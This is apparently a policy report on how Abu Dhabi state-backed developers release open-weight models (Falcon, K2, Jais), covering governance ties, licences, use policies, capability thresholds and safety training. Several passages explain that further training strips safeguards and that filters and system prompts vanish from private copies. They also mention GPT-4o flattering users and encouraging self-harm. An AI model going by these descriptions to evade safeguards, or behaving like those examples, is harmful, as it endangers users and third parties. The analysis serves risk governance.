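# Open-weight AI releases by Gulf state-backed developers, and what would happen if their models became dangerous

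## The developers and what it means to release model weights

Since 2023, three organisations backed by the government of Abu Dhabi, the capital of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), have published large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots, for anyone to download and run. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) makes the K2 models. G42, a technology group, developed the Arabic model Jais with MBZUAI and Cerebras, an American chip maker. Developers in the United States, China and Europe also publish models this way, but few of them have such close ties to a government. Those ties would matter if one of the three organisations trained a model that could give real help with a biological or cyber attack. Somebody in Abu Dhabi would then have to decide whether to publish it, and could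 not reverse the decision afterwards.

### Three developers and their ties to the state

TII is the most clearly governmental of the three. According to the Technology Innovation Institute's website, it belongs to the Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC), the government body in charge of Abu Dhabi's technology research. The Crown Prince of Abu Dhabi, Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chairs the council's board, according to Aletihad's *Khaled bin Mohamed bin Zayed chairs Advanced Technology Research Council board meeting* (2025). As of October 2026, TII's chief executive is Najwa Aaraj and the council's secretary general is Faisal Al Bannai, who also advises the UAE's president on strategic research. Both speak for the institute in Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), a newspaper report on the launch of new Falcon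 models.

MBZUAI was founded in 2019, and the state picks its trustees. In February 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, Deputy Ruler of Abu Dhabi, reconstituted the board under the directives of the UAE's president, according to MBZUAI's *Tahnoon bin Zayed issues resolution to reconstitute Board of Trustees* (2025). The new trustees included Lisa Su, who runs the American chip company AMD. *Leading with purpose*, MBZUAI's leadership page, lists Khaldoon Khalifa Al Mubarak, who also heads the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, as chairman and Eric Xing, a computer scientist, as president. Xing founded the Institute of Foundation Models (IFM), the unit that builds K2. IFM opened in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris, according to MBZUAI's 2026 announcement of the K2 Horizon models.

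G42 is a company chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Its investors include Mubadala and two American firms, Microsoft and the private equity firm Silver Lake, according to TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft has a minority stake, and its president, Brad Smith, sits on the board with Silver Lake's Egon Durban, according to Abu Dhabi Media Office's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs G42 Board of Directors meeting*. Peng Xiao is the chief executive and was still speaking for the company in July 2026 (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*). Bloomberg reported in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, so that G42 could keep buying advanced American chips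 after April 2027, but had made no final decision.

"State-backed" here covers a government institute, a university whose trustees the state appoints, and a company in which a state fund invests alongside American investors. A handful of people connect these formally separate bodies, and many of those people also sit on Abu Dhabi's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Technology Council, which makes the emirate's AI policy.

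| | AI council | ATRC (parent of TII) | MBZUAI | G42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed | Chairman | | Appointed the trustees | Chairman |
| Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed | Vice-chairman | Chairman | | |
| Khaldoon Al Mubarak | Secretary general | Board member | Chairman | Board member |
| Faisal Al Bannai | Member | Secretary general | | |
| Peng Xiao | Member | | Trustee | Chief executive |

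Abu Dhabi Media Office's *In his capacity as Ruler of Abu Dhabi, UAE President issues resolution* names the council's members. A 2024 copy of Advanced Technology Research Council's *Executive Board* lists Al Mubarak and G42's chief operating officer, Mansoor Al Mansoori, as members of the ATRC board, which sits above TII. Two more G42 directors, Jassem Al Zaabi and Martin Edelman, joined MBZUAI's board in 2025. These shared seats make it unlikely that one of the three would publish something major without the others' chairmen hearing of it first, though they are not a written power to block a model.

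Most of the evidence on how Gulf developers handle open weights comes from the United Arab Emirates, which has several model families, several kinds of licence and more than three years of releases to examine. Saudi Arabia published the weights of a seven-billion-parameter preview of its ALLaM model in 2025. HUMAIN, which is backed by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*, offered a larger version only through its own chat service. Qatar's national computing institute published a nine-billion-parameter Fanar model built on Google's Gemma.

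### What the weights are

A language model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text. Its program turns the text so far into numbers, combines them by multiplication and addition with a huge set of other numbers called parameters, or weights, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The weights start out random. During training, the developer's computers process vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjust each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next fragment more likely. By the end, the weights hold what the model has learned. The program that does the arithmetic is comparatively short and mostly standard.

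The valuable part of a model is a file. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion parameters. At two bytes each, a common storage format, they take up about 750 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary external drive. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and takes up less than two gigabytes; MBZUAI says it can run on a watch. Producing these files takes a large cluster of specialised chips and a skilled team, but copying them costs almost nothing.

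### From closed to fully open

Developers choose how much of a model to release. Some models are used only inside the company that trained them. Others are available through an API (application programming interface), which lets customers send text to a server and get text back without having the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer puts the weights online. A fully open release adds the training data, code, logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training. Outsiders can then study how training produced the model and, with enough hardware, try to reproduce it.

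Most models that people call "open source" are only open-weight. K2 Horizon is an exception, because MBZUAI published the weights, code, training data and methodology for all six models in the series. The parts of such a release can still have different licence terms. For an earlier model, K2 Think V2, the European Open Source AI Index's *K2* (2026) records a standard open licence for the code and weights, but calls the licensing of the datasets "complicated".

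A fully open release is much more useful to researchers than open weights, since nobody can reproduce a training run from the weights alone, but it probably adds little to the risk of misuse. Someone who wants to use a model for harm needs the weights and has little use for training logs, though a well-funded group might learn something from the data and the recipe. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) accordingly places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public.

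Releasing model weights has considerable benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists many of them: outsiders can check a developer's claims about its model, organisations can keep sensitive data on site, and speakers of languages that commercial developers neglect can adapt a model to their needs. The last of these has obvious appeal in an Arabic-speaking country.

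### Licences and acceptable use policies

Downloaded weights come with a licence that sets out what people may lawfully do with them. The usual permissive licence is Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, modify and resell the work, with few conditions beyond keeping the legal notices attached. K2 Horizon's models and code are released under it.

A custom licence is one that the developer writes itself, and it can include royalties, limits on hosting or banned uses. Open Future's *Falcon 180B, open source AI and control over compute* (2023) explains that TII based its licence for Falcon 180B, a 2023 model, on Apache 2.0 and added restrictions on how people may use the model. TII also required cloud companies to get a separate licence before selling shared access to it. The use restrictions address misuse, but the hosting clause concerns who earns money from the model,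 so a developer could drop or tighten that clause without changing its views on safety. Either addition is enough to take a licence outside the accepted definition of open source.

An acceptable use policy is a list of uses that a licence forbids. Plain Apache 2.0 doesn't include one. A bank or a hospital will follow the policy, because a breach could end its licence and bring a lawsuit, and the developer can cite the policy when it asks a website to remove a harmful variant. But the policy does very little to stop someone who downloads the model and ignores the terms. A company that serves a model through its own API can check who its customers are, watch for abuse and cut people off. Casper, O’Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that nobody can do this centrally for copies on private machines.

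### Why publication cannot be undone

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were soon downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. If that model had had a similar fault, OpenAI could have deleted its own copy and posted a better one, but it could not have changed or removed the copies people had already downloaded.

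Casper and colleagues accept that a model becomes much less accessible when its developer deletes the original and stops offering it, and for an obscure model that might be nearly enough. Deletion works poorly for a popular model, or for one that a determined group has already saved. Corrections are also limited, since they help only where the people running the old version choose to install the new one. Apache 2.0 grants its copyright permission perpetually and irrevocably, so a developer that changes its policy can apply the change only to later models.

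The developer also cannot see how people use their copies of the model, so it cannot detect misuse and usually cannot trace a harmful result back to the person responsible. Further training can remove a model's safeguards, sometimes without the user intending it, and Casper and colleagues conclude that no safeguard withstands enough further training.

The largest models need expensive hardware and expertise to run and modify, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced actors. This somewhat reduces the concern about a 375-billion-parameter model, but not about a small one.

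A developer that withholds a model can still publish it later, but publication can't be undone. Tse and colleagues argue that open developers should for this reason set lower warning levels than closed ones. Their argument carries extra weight because Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models itself.

### Dangerous capability thresholds

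Developers call those warning levels dangerous capability thresholds. Each is a level of ability at which a developer says, in advance, that it will need stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one under which the developer will add security measures, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices to create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The biological part of such a test checks whether a person with no relevant training gets materially closer to a usable weapon with the model than without it.

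OpenAI's policy has two tiers for cyberattacks. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which would include a system that automates much of what skilled attackers now do by hand. It is "Critical" if it could open unprecedented routes to severe harm. The policy is then to halt further development until OpenAI's safeguards meet a stricter standard.

Developers' risk thresholds are vague, and most developers do not put an explicit number on the risk they will accept. In 2025, several tightened their safeguards because they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, though they had not shown that it had. The policies that set these thresholds are voluntary, and outsiders have so far done little to check whether companies follow them.

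Real-time monitoring and deployment controls work only while the developer keeps the weights private, so a developer that promises these safeguards and then publishes the weights can no longer keep that promise. It can withhold the model, or offer it through an API for a while to see how people use it. It can also filter the training data to keep the model from learning dangerous information. Casper and colleagues report experiments in which filtering greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks, and another, on gpt-oss, in which it failed. Whether filtering can work for hacking is an open question, because the knowledge attackers use overlaps heavily with what defenders need.

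One reasonable argument for publishing anyway is that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and other tools. If an equally capable model is already online, one more changes little. The argument supports releases by developers that trail others, but it weakens as they approach the frontier. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues cited estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by six to twelve months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* describes a gap that has since narrowed considerably. Closed developers have been reporting that their models are close to the thresholds. G42 is the only one of the three Abu Dhabi developers whose threshold policy the *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets out.

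## Falcon and its changing licences, 2023 to 2026

TII has published no frontier safety framework, so the best written evidence of how it handles risk is in its models' licences and release notes. Between May 2023 and December 2024 it used six licences for the Falcon family. They regulate what users may do, and none commits TII to publishing or withholding its next model.

### Falcon 40B: from royalties to Apache 2.0

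The first Falcon model to attract wide attention had 40 billion parameters. According to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi makes its Falcon 40B AI model open source* (2023), ATRC announced on 25 May 2023 that it was making the model open source for research and commercial use. But the TII Falcon LLM License, which TII wrote for the model that month, required anyone who expected to earn revenue from it to apply for permission (TII, 2023). Others could use, modify and share it free of charge. TII would set a royalty in its written reply to each applicant, and the default was 10% of annual revenue from the model above $1 million. At that rate, a company that made $3 million a year from a Falcon product would have owed TII $200,000.

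Non-commercial users had to share their modified versions under the same licence. The licence also counted any model trained on Falcon's output as a derivative of Falcon, so the same rules applied to it. The conditions concerned money, credit and the sharing of modifications. TII set no acceptable use policy and did not forbid any particular use.

TII soon dropped the royalty, moving Falcon 40B to Apache 2.0 on 31 May and citing global demand for inclusive access to AI. TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) described access to the model as "unrestricted" and said that Apache 2.0 ensures the availability of "safe and powerful open-source software". Apache 2.0 does nothing to make a model less dangerous. TII also can't revoke the licence, so Falcon 40B remains the least restricted of the larger Falcon models.

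The abandoned licence covered six named models and explicitly excluded all other sizes and versions of Falcon. TII set the terms of each release separately from the start, and soon varied them.

### Falcon 180B and the hosting clause

In September 2023 TII released Falcon 180B, a model more than four times as large. According to its model card, *falcon-180B*, TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens (words or word fragments) of mostly web text, using up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud. In the same card, TII recommends at least 400 gigabytes of memory, or about eight of the larger A100 chips, so few individuals could run the model well even though anyone could download it.

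For Falcon 180B, TII replaced Apache 2.0 with a custom licence that restricts hosting and adds an acceptable use policy. Section 9 of the licence defines "hosting use" as offering other people shared or managed access to the model through an API, either to run it or to fine-tune it (train it further on new data) (TII, 2024). Anyone who wants to do this must get TII's written permission and a separate licence. Applications that use Falcon in the background are exempt, so a law firm could build a document assistant on Falcon 180B without asking, but a cloud company would need permission to rent out the model itself.

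The licence contains a drafting error. It requires people who redistribute the model to pass on the hosting restrictions "as set out in Section 8", but section 8 is about trademarks.

Open Future considered the clause anti-competitive. TII had trained the model on Amazon's cloud, and Amazon was offering it to customers with no sign that the restriction applied to it. No details of their arrangement were public, so the suggestion that the clause protected Amazon's position was an inference, though a reasonable one.

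Section 9 doesn't require hosts to check their customers or watch for misuse. It leaves all the conditions to the separate licence. A developer could use a hosting clause to improve safety by giving permission only to hosts that do both, but a person running a private copy needs no hosting permission.

### A policy that TII can rewrite

The other addition requires every user to follow the latest version of the acceptable use policy on TII's website. TII may update the policy "from time to time", and users are responsible for checking the page. Someone who downloaded Falcon 180B in 2023 therefore agreed to follow rules that TII might write years later.

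Users noticed this quickly. In the Hugging Face discussion *Falcon 40B license vs 180B*, one user warned that TII could wait until a company depended on Falcon, then put it out of business by adding a line to the policy. The user thought the new terms were worse than the original royalties. In *What are the key differences between "Falcon-180B TII license" and Apache 2.0*, the user wrh00 asked whether TII could effectively nullify a licence it had already granted.

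The licence doesn't settle whether TII can withdraw permission once given. It grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" copyright licence, but subject to its other terms, including compliance with the current use policy. The only express termination clause ends a user's patent rights if that user brings a patent lawsuit over the model. The most natural reading is probably that TII can't cancel everyone's permission outright, but can say that the licence doesn't cover a newly forbidden use.

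The clause that worried these users is the most useful one in the licence for safety. If researchers discovered that a Falcon model was unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, TII could forbid that use the next day, and the ban would apply to copies people already had. Only law-abiding users would comply, but TII could not impose such a ban under Apache 2.0.

### Four prohibitions and a dangerous model

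TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) for Falcon 180B is only a few lines long. It forbids using the model:

- in any way that breaks applicable law, whether local, national or international
- for the purpose of exploiting or harming minors or other living beings
- to create or spread verifiably false information in order to harm others
- to defame, disparage or harass others

The list does not mention weapons or cyberattacks, but most serious misuse would still break the policy because it would be illegal. Someone who used Falcon to help make a biological weapon would also break the ban on harming living beings, if the purpose was to hurt people. A criminal gang that used it to write ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) would mainly break the ban on unlawful use, since its purpose is money.

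The policy is harder to apply in other cases. A government's hacking unit may be acting legally under its own country's law, and states disagree about what international law forbids in cyberspace. A user could remove a model's safeguards and post the result online, which is legal in most places and not mentioned in any of the four prohibitions. Whoever posts it would have to pass on the licence and the policy and mark the files as changed, but the policy is unlikely to stop people who download the altered model for an attack.

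Parts of the policy are also oddly broad. Read literally, its ban on disparaging others would cover a harsh restaurant review written with Falcon. The policy looks like a general code of conduct that wasn't written with dangerous capabilities particularly in mind.

TII has more specific rules for the Falcon mobile app, which it runs itself. The app's terms, in force since November 2025, forbid content that promotes violence or terrorism, as well as attempts to bypass safety systems. They also let TII suspend an account without notice if it believes the user poses a risk. Even these terms mention malware only in connection with damage to the app. But TII can enforce them because it controls the app's accounts.

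### Enforcing the terms against a stranger

TII cannot see how people use private copies of Falcon, so it would struggle to learn that someone had broken the model policy. It would then have to identify the user and find a court willing to hear the case. The app's terms specify the law and courts of the UAE, but the licences for the downloadable models have no governing-law clause, so the parties might first have to argue about which country's law applies.

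Hugging Face adds a small obstacle, because users have to log in and accept the licence and the policy to get Falcon 180B from TII's own page there. This records the user's account, but not necessarily their real name. There are also copies elsewhere, including one user's Falcon 180B repository, which contains TII's (2023) licence with the user's own name filled in as the copyright holder. Someone who got the model from a copy like this might never have any contact with TII.

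The number of copies makes tracing harder still. By May 2025 people had downloaded Falcon models more than 55 million times, according to Middle East AI News' *Falcon 3 LLM series gets first Arabic model*. That figure counts downloads, not separate users, and most of the downloads were surely harmless.

The terms have more force against businesses. Anyone who distributes a Falcon model or a modified version must include the use restrictions in their own agreements as enforceable provisions. If a software company builds a product on Falcon and a customer misuses it, the company has a contractual reason to cut the customer off. But TII could not realistically enforce the policy against an anonymous downloader, and even a successful lawsuit would come after the harm.

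### The argument over "open source"

TII and the press have continued to describe Falcon as open source. Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII launches Arabic version of its Falcon LLM* described all Falcon models that way in 2025, in a sentence that also mentioned TII's custom licence. Aletihad called Falcon H1R 7B, a small reasoning model, open source in 2026. TII has sometimes been more careful, calling Falcon 180B an "open access" model, a term that normally refers to academic publishing.

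Open Future called this kind of labelling openwashing, meaning that a developer takes credit for openness while imposing terms that break the accepted standard. It argued that one addition to the Falcon 180B licence, the limits on harmful use, was a serious attempt to balance sharing against risk, even though some supporters of open source reject such limits. It was much more critical of the other addition, the hosting clause, which restricted competition.

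TII dropped that clause in 2024, so the stronger objection does not apply to the later licences. However, the European Open Source AI Index, which grades models on how much their developers release, describes the licence for the 34-billion-parameter Falcon-H1 as "not an open license" (OSAI Index's *Falcon*). The index also found no training code and only a small sample of the web data used to train the model, so Falcon-H1 is an open-weight release but well short of a fully open one.

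In TII's defence, most developers will hardly notice the difference, because they can download a Falcon model, change it and sell products based on it without paying. But the critics are right about the definition, since an open-source licence can't reserve the right to add new forbidden uses. The loose label also limits what one can infer from TII's stated commitment to open source. TII has used the term for releases with royalties, hosting permits and a policy it can change at will, and would probably use it for tighter terms on a dangerous model too.

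### Smaller models and a standard licence

TII released Falcon 2 in May 2024. It has 11 billion parameters and comes in a text version and another that can also process images. Its licence has no hosting section and no royalties, but it keeps the acceptable use policy and TII's right to change it. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for the model repeats the four prohibitions word for word. At one point Hugging Face listed the model's licence as "unknown", and a licence file proposed for the page, TII's *LICENSE.txt*, contained only a link to a test version of TII's website.

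In August 2024 TII released Falcon Mamba 7B. Most language models compare each new word fragment with all the earlier ones, which takes a lot of computation in long texts. Mamba models instead keep a running summary of fixed size. TII applied the same four prohibitions to this model.

Falcon 3 came out in December 2024, in sizes from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters according to Hugging Face. With it TII introduced a general licence, the TII Falcon License, which applies to any model TII marks with it. TII's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2024) for Falcon 3 still has the original four prohibitions. By then TII had written the policy four times in fifteen months without adding prohibitions on weapons, cyberattacks or the removal of safeguards, although public debate about those risks had grown considerably.

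The same general licence covered Falcon-H1, a series of hybrid models released in May 2025 that combine Mamba with the usual transformer design. The models range from 0.5 billion to 34 billion parameters. In the same week, TII announced Falcon Arabic, which has 7 billion parameters. It offered a chat preview but did not make the weights available for download at launch. Middle East AI News reported that TII might release them later under a special licence, and did not link the delay to safety.

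TII made two more releases in January 2026. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) presented Arabic models with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters, and TII built Falcon H1R 7B for step-by-step reasoning. The Decoder reported that TII had put the reasoning model on Hugging Face in a full version and a quantized one, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model can run on cheaper hardware.

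The newest models are smaller and more specialised. *Falcon-Emirati* (Alsuwaidi, 2026) introduced a 7-billion-parameter model for the Emirati dialect on 6 October. *Introducing Falcon ASR* (Muneer, Saraf and Gundluru, 2026) presented a speech recognition model the next day. The launch also included Falcon OCR Arabic, which extracts Arabic text from images and documents. Al Bayan reported that users would get Falcon-Emirati through TII's Falcon Chat service, but did not give a licence for any of the three models.

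| Model | Released | Parameters | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon 40B | May 2023 | 40 billion | Custom with royalties, then Apache 2.0 from 31 May |
| Falcon 180B | September 2023 | 180 billion | Custom, with use policy and hosting clause |
| Falcon 2 11B | May 2024 | 11 billion | Custom, with use policy |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | August 2024 | 7 billion | Custom, with use policy |
| Falcon 3 | December 2024 | 1 to 10 billion | TII Falcon License, with use policy |
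| Falcon-H1 | May 2025 | 0.5 to 34 billion | TII Falcon License, with use policy |
| Falcon Arabic | May 2025 | 7 billion | No download at launch |
| Falcon-H1-Arabic | January 2026 | 3, 7 and 34 billion | Not named in TII's announcement |
| Falcon H1R 7B | January 2026 | 7 billion | TII Falcon License, with use policy |
| Falcon-Emirati | October 2026 | 7 billion | Not given in Al Bayan's launch report |
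| Falcon-ASR | October 2026 | 1.6 billion | Not given in Al Bayan's launch report |
| Falcon OCR Arabic | October 2026 | Not given | Not given in Al Bayan's launch report |

### Whether TII has stopped training large models

The largest model in the table since Falcon 180B has 34 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many. MBZUAI's largest K2 Horizon model is about eleven times the size of that 34-billion-parameter model. If Abu Dhabi still wants a very large open model of its own, MBZUAI now seems to be the one building it.

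TII's researchers present the change as a choice. In TII's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI*, Hakim Hacid, the chief researcher at its AI centre, said that TII had deliberately put efficiency ahead of scale with Falcon H1R. In TII's *Why teaching Arabic to AI is hard*, he said of the Arabic models, "Performance is not just about scale." At the October 2026 launch, he said the team was concentrating on specialised abilities in language, speech and documents, where Arabic AI still has a lot of room to improve.

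TII does not say in any of these statements that it has given up on large models. It explains why particular small models are good, which an institute would do whether or not it was training a larger one. The record shows only that TII has released no model above 34 billion parameters for more than three years and has not announced a plan to release one.

Parameter counts are also an imperfect guide to ability. TII reported that its 34-billion-parameter Arabic model scored about 75% on a leaderboard of Arabic tests, ahead of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Falcon H1R averaged 49.5% across four benchmarks, against 46.2% for Qwen3 32B, a Chinese model more than four times its size. It does this partly by making several attempts at a problem and discarding those with the lowest confidence. The Decoder cautioned that benchmark scores are only loosely related to real-world performance,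 especially for small models.

A small model that became dangerous would be harder to contain than Falcon 180B, because a 7-billion-parameter model takes up only about 14 gigabytes and can run on a good gaming computer. But TII compares its small models with other open models of modest size, and Falcon-Emirati's headline result is 84.83% on a test of Emirati dialect and culture. On this evidence, the current Falcon models are unlikely to be the first in Abu Dhabi to reach a dangerous capability threshold.

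### Testing for dangerous capabilities

TII's release documents cover accuracy in much more detail than misuse. Under risks, the Falcon 180B model card lists poor performance in languages the model was not trained on and the repetition of stereotypes from the web. For evaluation, it refers readers to a public leaderboard and a forthcoming paper, and it reports no test of whether the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. TII recommends that users add "guardrails and appropriate precautions" before putting the model into production. This is sensible advice for a company, but it does not stop someone who wants a model without guardrails.

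The announcement of Falcon-H1-Arabic, more than two years later, follows the same pattern. Its section on responsible AI covers bias, invented information and weaker performance on very long texts, and TII again asks users to evaluate the models themselves. TII describes training the models to follow instructions, stay coherent and be more helpful, but does not mention training them to refuse dangerous requests. Al Bayan's account of the October 2026 launch gives results for dialect and speech recognition but does not mention dangerous capabilities.

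This omission is minor for a speech recogniser or a 7-billion-parameter model of the Emirati dialect. Much stronger models are already free to download, so releasing these adds almost no risk, and TII would learn very little from an expensive biosecurity test.

The concern is harder to dismiss with Falcon 180B, the closest TII has come to the frontier. When it was released, Open Future ranked it level with Google's PaLM 2 and behind only GPT-4 among the best-known closed models. TII published the weights without reporting any tests for dangerous capabilities. Such testing was still uncommon in 2023, and nobody has shown that the model gave attackers meaningful help.

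## Jais, the Arabic model from G42, MBZUAI and Cerebras

G42 and its partners have published much more about safety than TII has, though mostly about offensive language and politically sensitive answers. Jais is an Arabic and English model that G42's subsidiary Inception developed with MBZUAI and Cerebras. The three main releases, in 2023, 2024 and 2025, all use the Apache 2.0 licence, so Jais has never had the royalties or hosting clauses that TII tried with Falcon.

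### A shortage of Arabic text

The first Jais model, released in August 2023, has 13 billion parameters. The main obstacle to building it was a shortage of Arabic data, according to *Jais and Jais-chat* (Sahu, Jia and colleagues, 2023). The team gathered 55 billion tokens of Arabic from websites, news, books and other sources, then machine-translated English books and Wikipedia articles to reach 72 billion. Under a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per parameter, that would suit a model of about 4 billion parameters. The team's own estimate was 6 to 7 billion, about half the size they wanted.

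The developers made up the difference with English text. Adding English worsened the Arabic of small test models but improved it in models with 6.7 billion parameters or more. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on two parts English to one part Arabic clearly beat a 30-billion-parameter model trained on Arabic alone. The final mix had 116 billion Arabic tokens (the 72 billion, repeated 1.6 times), 232 billion English tokens and 46 billion tokens of computer code.

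About 36 billion of the English tokens came from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The team describes filters for noise, duplicates and badly formatted text, but none for hazardous biology. The omission was normal in 2023, and the model was too weak for it to matter. The chat version averaged 38.5% on English knowledge tests where random guessing would score 25%.

### A 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama 2

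Inception next published a much larger range of models. Its *Jais Family Model Card* lists 20 models in eight sizes, from 590 million to 70 billion parameters. Half are base models, which continue a text, and half are chat versions of them. Combs (2024) reported in *UAE-developed LLM Jais 70B aims to democratise access to AI* that the largest model launched that August.

The largest model that Inception and Cerebras trained from scratch for this family had 30 billion parameters. They made the 70-billion-parameter one by adapting Llama 2, which Meta had already released. Adapting a model is far cheaper than training one from scratch. They first added 32,000 Arabic tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary. Next they trained only the numerical representations of tokens, on about 15 billion tokens of English and Arabic, and then they trained the whole model. In total, they trained the 70-billion-parameter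 version on 371 billion tokens, 334 billion of them Arabic.

Meta released Llama 2 under a custom licence with an acceptable use policy. Inception labelled its adapted versions Apache 2.0, but that probably didn't remove Meta's conditions. Inception also writes on the model card that using the models in any way that breaks the law is "prohibited". Apache 2.0 contains no such rule, so it is unclear whether that sentence binds anyone.

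### Jais 2

MBZUAI (2025) announced Jais 2 jointly with Inception and Cerebras on 9 December 2025. The partners trained two versions from scratch, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Jais 2* (Anwar, Freihat and colleagues, 2026) reports a corpus of 624 billion Arabic tokens, almost nine times the size of the first Jais corpus. The main training mix was 28% Arabic, 40% general web text, 20% mathematics, 10% code and 2% synthetic text.

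These figures imply a total of about 2.2 trillion tokens. The usual approximation of six FLOP per parameter per token puts the larger model's training compute at roughly 9 × 10²³ FLOP, about 30 times that of the first Jais.

| Release | Parameters | Training text (tokens) | Licence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jais, August 2023 | 13 billion | 395 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Jais family, 2024, from scratch | 590 million to 30 billion | 480 billion to 1.67 trillion | Apache 2.0 |
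| Jais family, 2024, adapted from Llama 2 | 7, 13 and 70 billion | 39 to 371 billion, on top of Llama 2's own training | Apache 2.0, but see above |
| Jais 2, December 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | About 2.2 trillion | Apache 2.0 |

Jais 2 is strongest on Arabic culture. The larger model got 79% on a test of Arab cooking, ahead of every other open model in the comparison, and 85% on the traditional interpretation of dreams, where the next best got 68%. It is less impressive in English, where it scored 75.5% on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 80.7% and the Chinese model Qwen2.5 scored 82.8%. Both are of similar size and have been free to download since 2024.

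Someone looking for help with a pathogen or a cyberattack would therefore have gained little from Jais 2. The case for low marginal risk is weaker for fraud and propaganda in Arabic. The training data covers 17 varieties of Arabic, and a model that writes convincingly in a local dialect could help a scammer in a way that a better English model might not.

### Who does the work and who publishes it

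Inception is the commercial partner. In MBZUAI's launch statement for the first version, *Meet “Jais”, The World’s Most Advanced Arabic Large Language Model*, Inception describes its role as linking universities, business and regulators and speeding up the commercialisation of AI. The 2023 paper lists 31 authors, of whom 14 worked at MBZUAI, ten at Inception and seven at Cerebras, so the university was already supplying much of the research.

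MBZUAI's share of the work seems to have grown. It is not among the developers named on the 2024 model card, but its Institute of Foundation Models is listed first among the three organisations behind Jais 2. None of the ten Inception authors from 2023 is a core contributor to Jais 2, though five appear in a second list of contributors. But Inception may have put newer staff on the project.

Inception, a G42 subsidiary, has kept control of distribution. It holds the copyright in the 2024 family, and the partners announced that Jais 2 would be available from Inception's Hugging Face account. If G42's management objected to a release, it could tell Inception not to upload the files. MBZUAI could in principle publish a copy itself, but no public document sets out whether its agreement with Inception would allow that.

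### Where the partners trained Jais

Cerebras makes unusually large chips, each cut from a whole silicon wafer. It built a series of supercomputers called Condor Galaxy with G42. Sahu and colleagues did the final training of the first Jais on 16 Cerebras machines in Condor Galaxy 1, which is in Santa Clara, California. Inception says it also used Condor Galaxy for the 2024 family, but does not specify which of the supercomputers.

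The partners used up to 64 machines across Condor Galaxy 1 and 2 to train Jais 2. Anwar and colleagues don't give a location for either supercomputer, but Cerebras and G42 planned to build the first three in the series in the United States, so the second is very probably there too. One late stage of training, a form of reinforcement learning, ran on Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, and Anwar and colleagues don't say where those were.

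During training, these supercomputers keep all of a model's weights in a central memory unit, which sends them out one layer at a time. Each machine works on a different batch of text and returns its corrections, which the memory unit uses to update the weights. The weights of the first Jais were therefore in California before anyone in Abu Dhabi could have published them, which would matter if American law restricted the export of model weights.

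Cerebras has its own reason to want Jais released, because a well-known public model advertises its chips better than one a customer keeps private. Cerebras chief executive Andrew Feldman said at the 2023 launch that the model showed how easy Condor Galaxy 1 was to use.

### Safety training in the weights and around them

Sahu and colleagues taught the first Jais chat model to refuse harmful requests by training it on polite refusals. They started with about 1,000 Arabic examples on religion and politics and about 6,000 English questions designed to provoke harmful answers, which they translated into Arabic. The finished safety sets made up about 45,000 of the nearly 10 million question-and-answer pairs used to train the model, or less than 0.5%.

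Before this training, the model suggested buying a gun when asked about killing as many people as possible for one dollar. Afterwards, it refused to answer. The team prints five such comparisons but does not report how often the finished model still gave a harmful answer.

The partners added further protections on their own chat website. A keyword filter and two classifiers, small models that detect hateful and offensive language, blocked some questions before they reached Jais. A system prompt, which is a hidden instruction, also directed the model to avoid harmful content. None of these protections is part of the weights, so someone running a private copy can leave them out. That person doesn't need to undo the refusal training either, because the partners also published the base model, which never had it.

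Cerebras advertised a more rigorous alignment process for Jais 2, and the safety data grew considerably. Anwar and colleagues generated 116,000 safety questions and answers, 66,000 of them about regional subjects such as governance, repression, foreign policy and religious conflict. They added 136,000 examples that explain whether a phrase is offensive and why.

### What the safety tests measured

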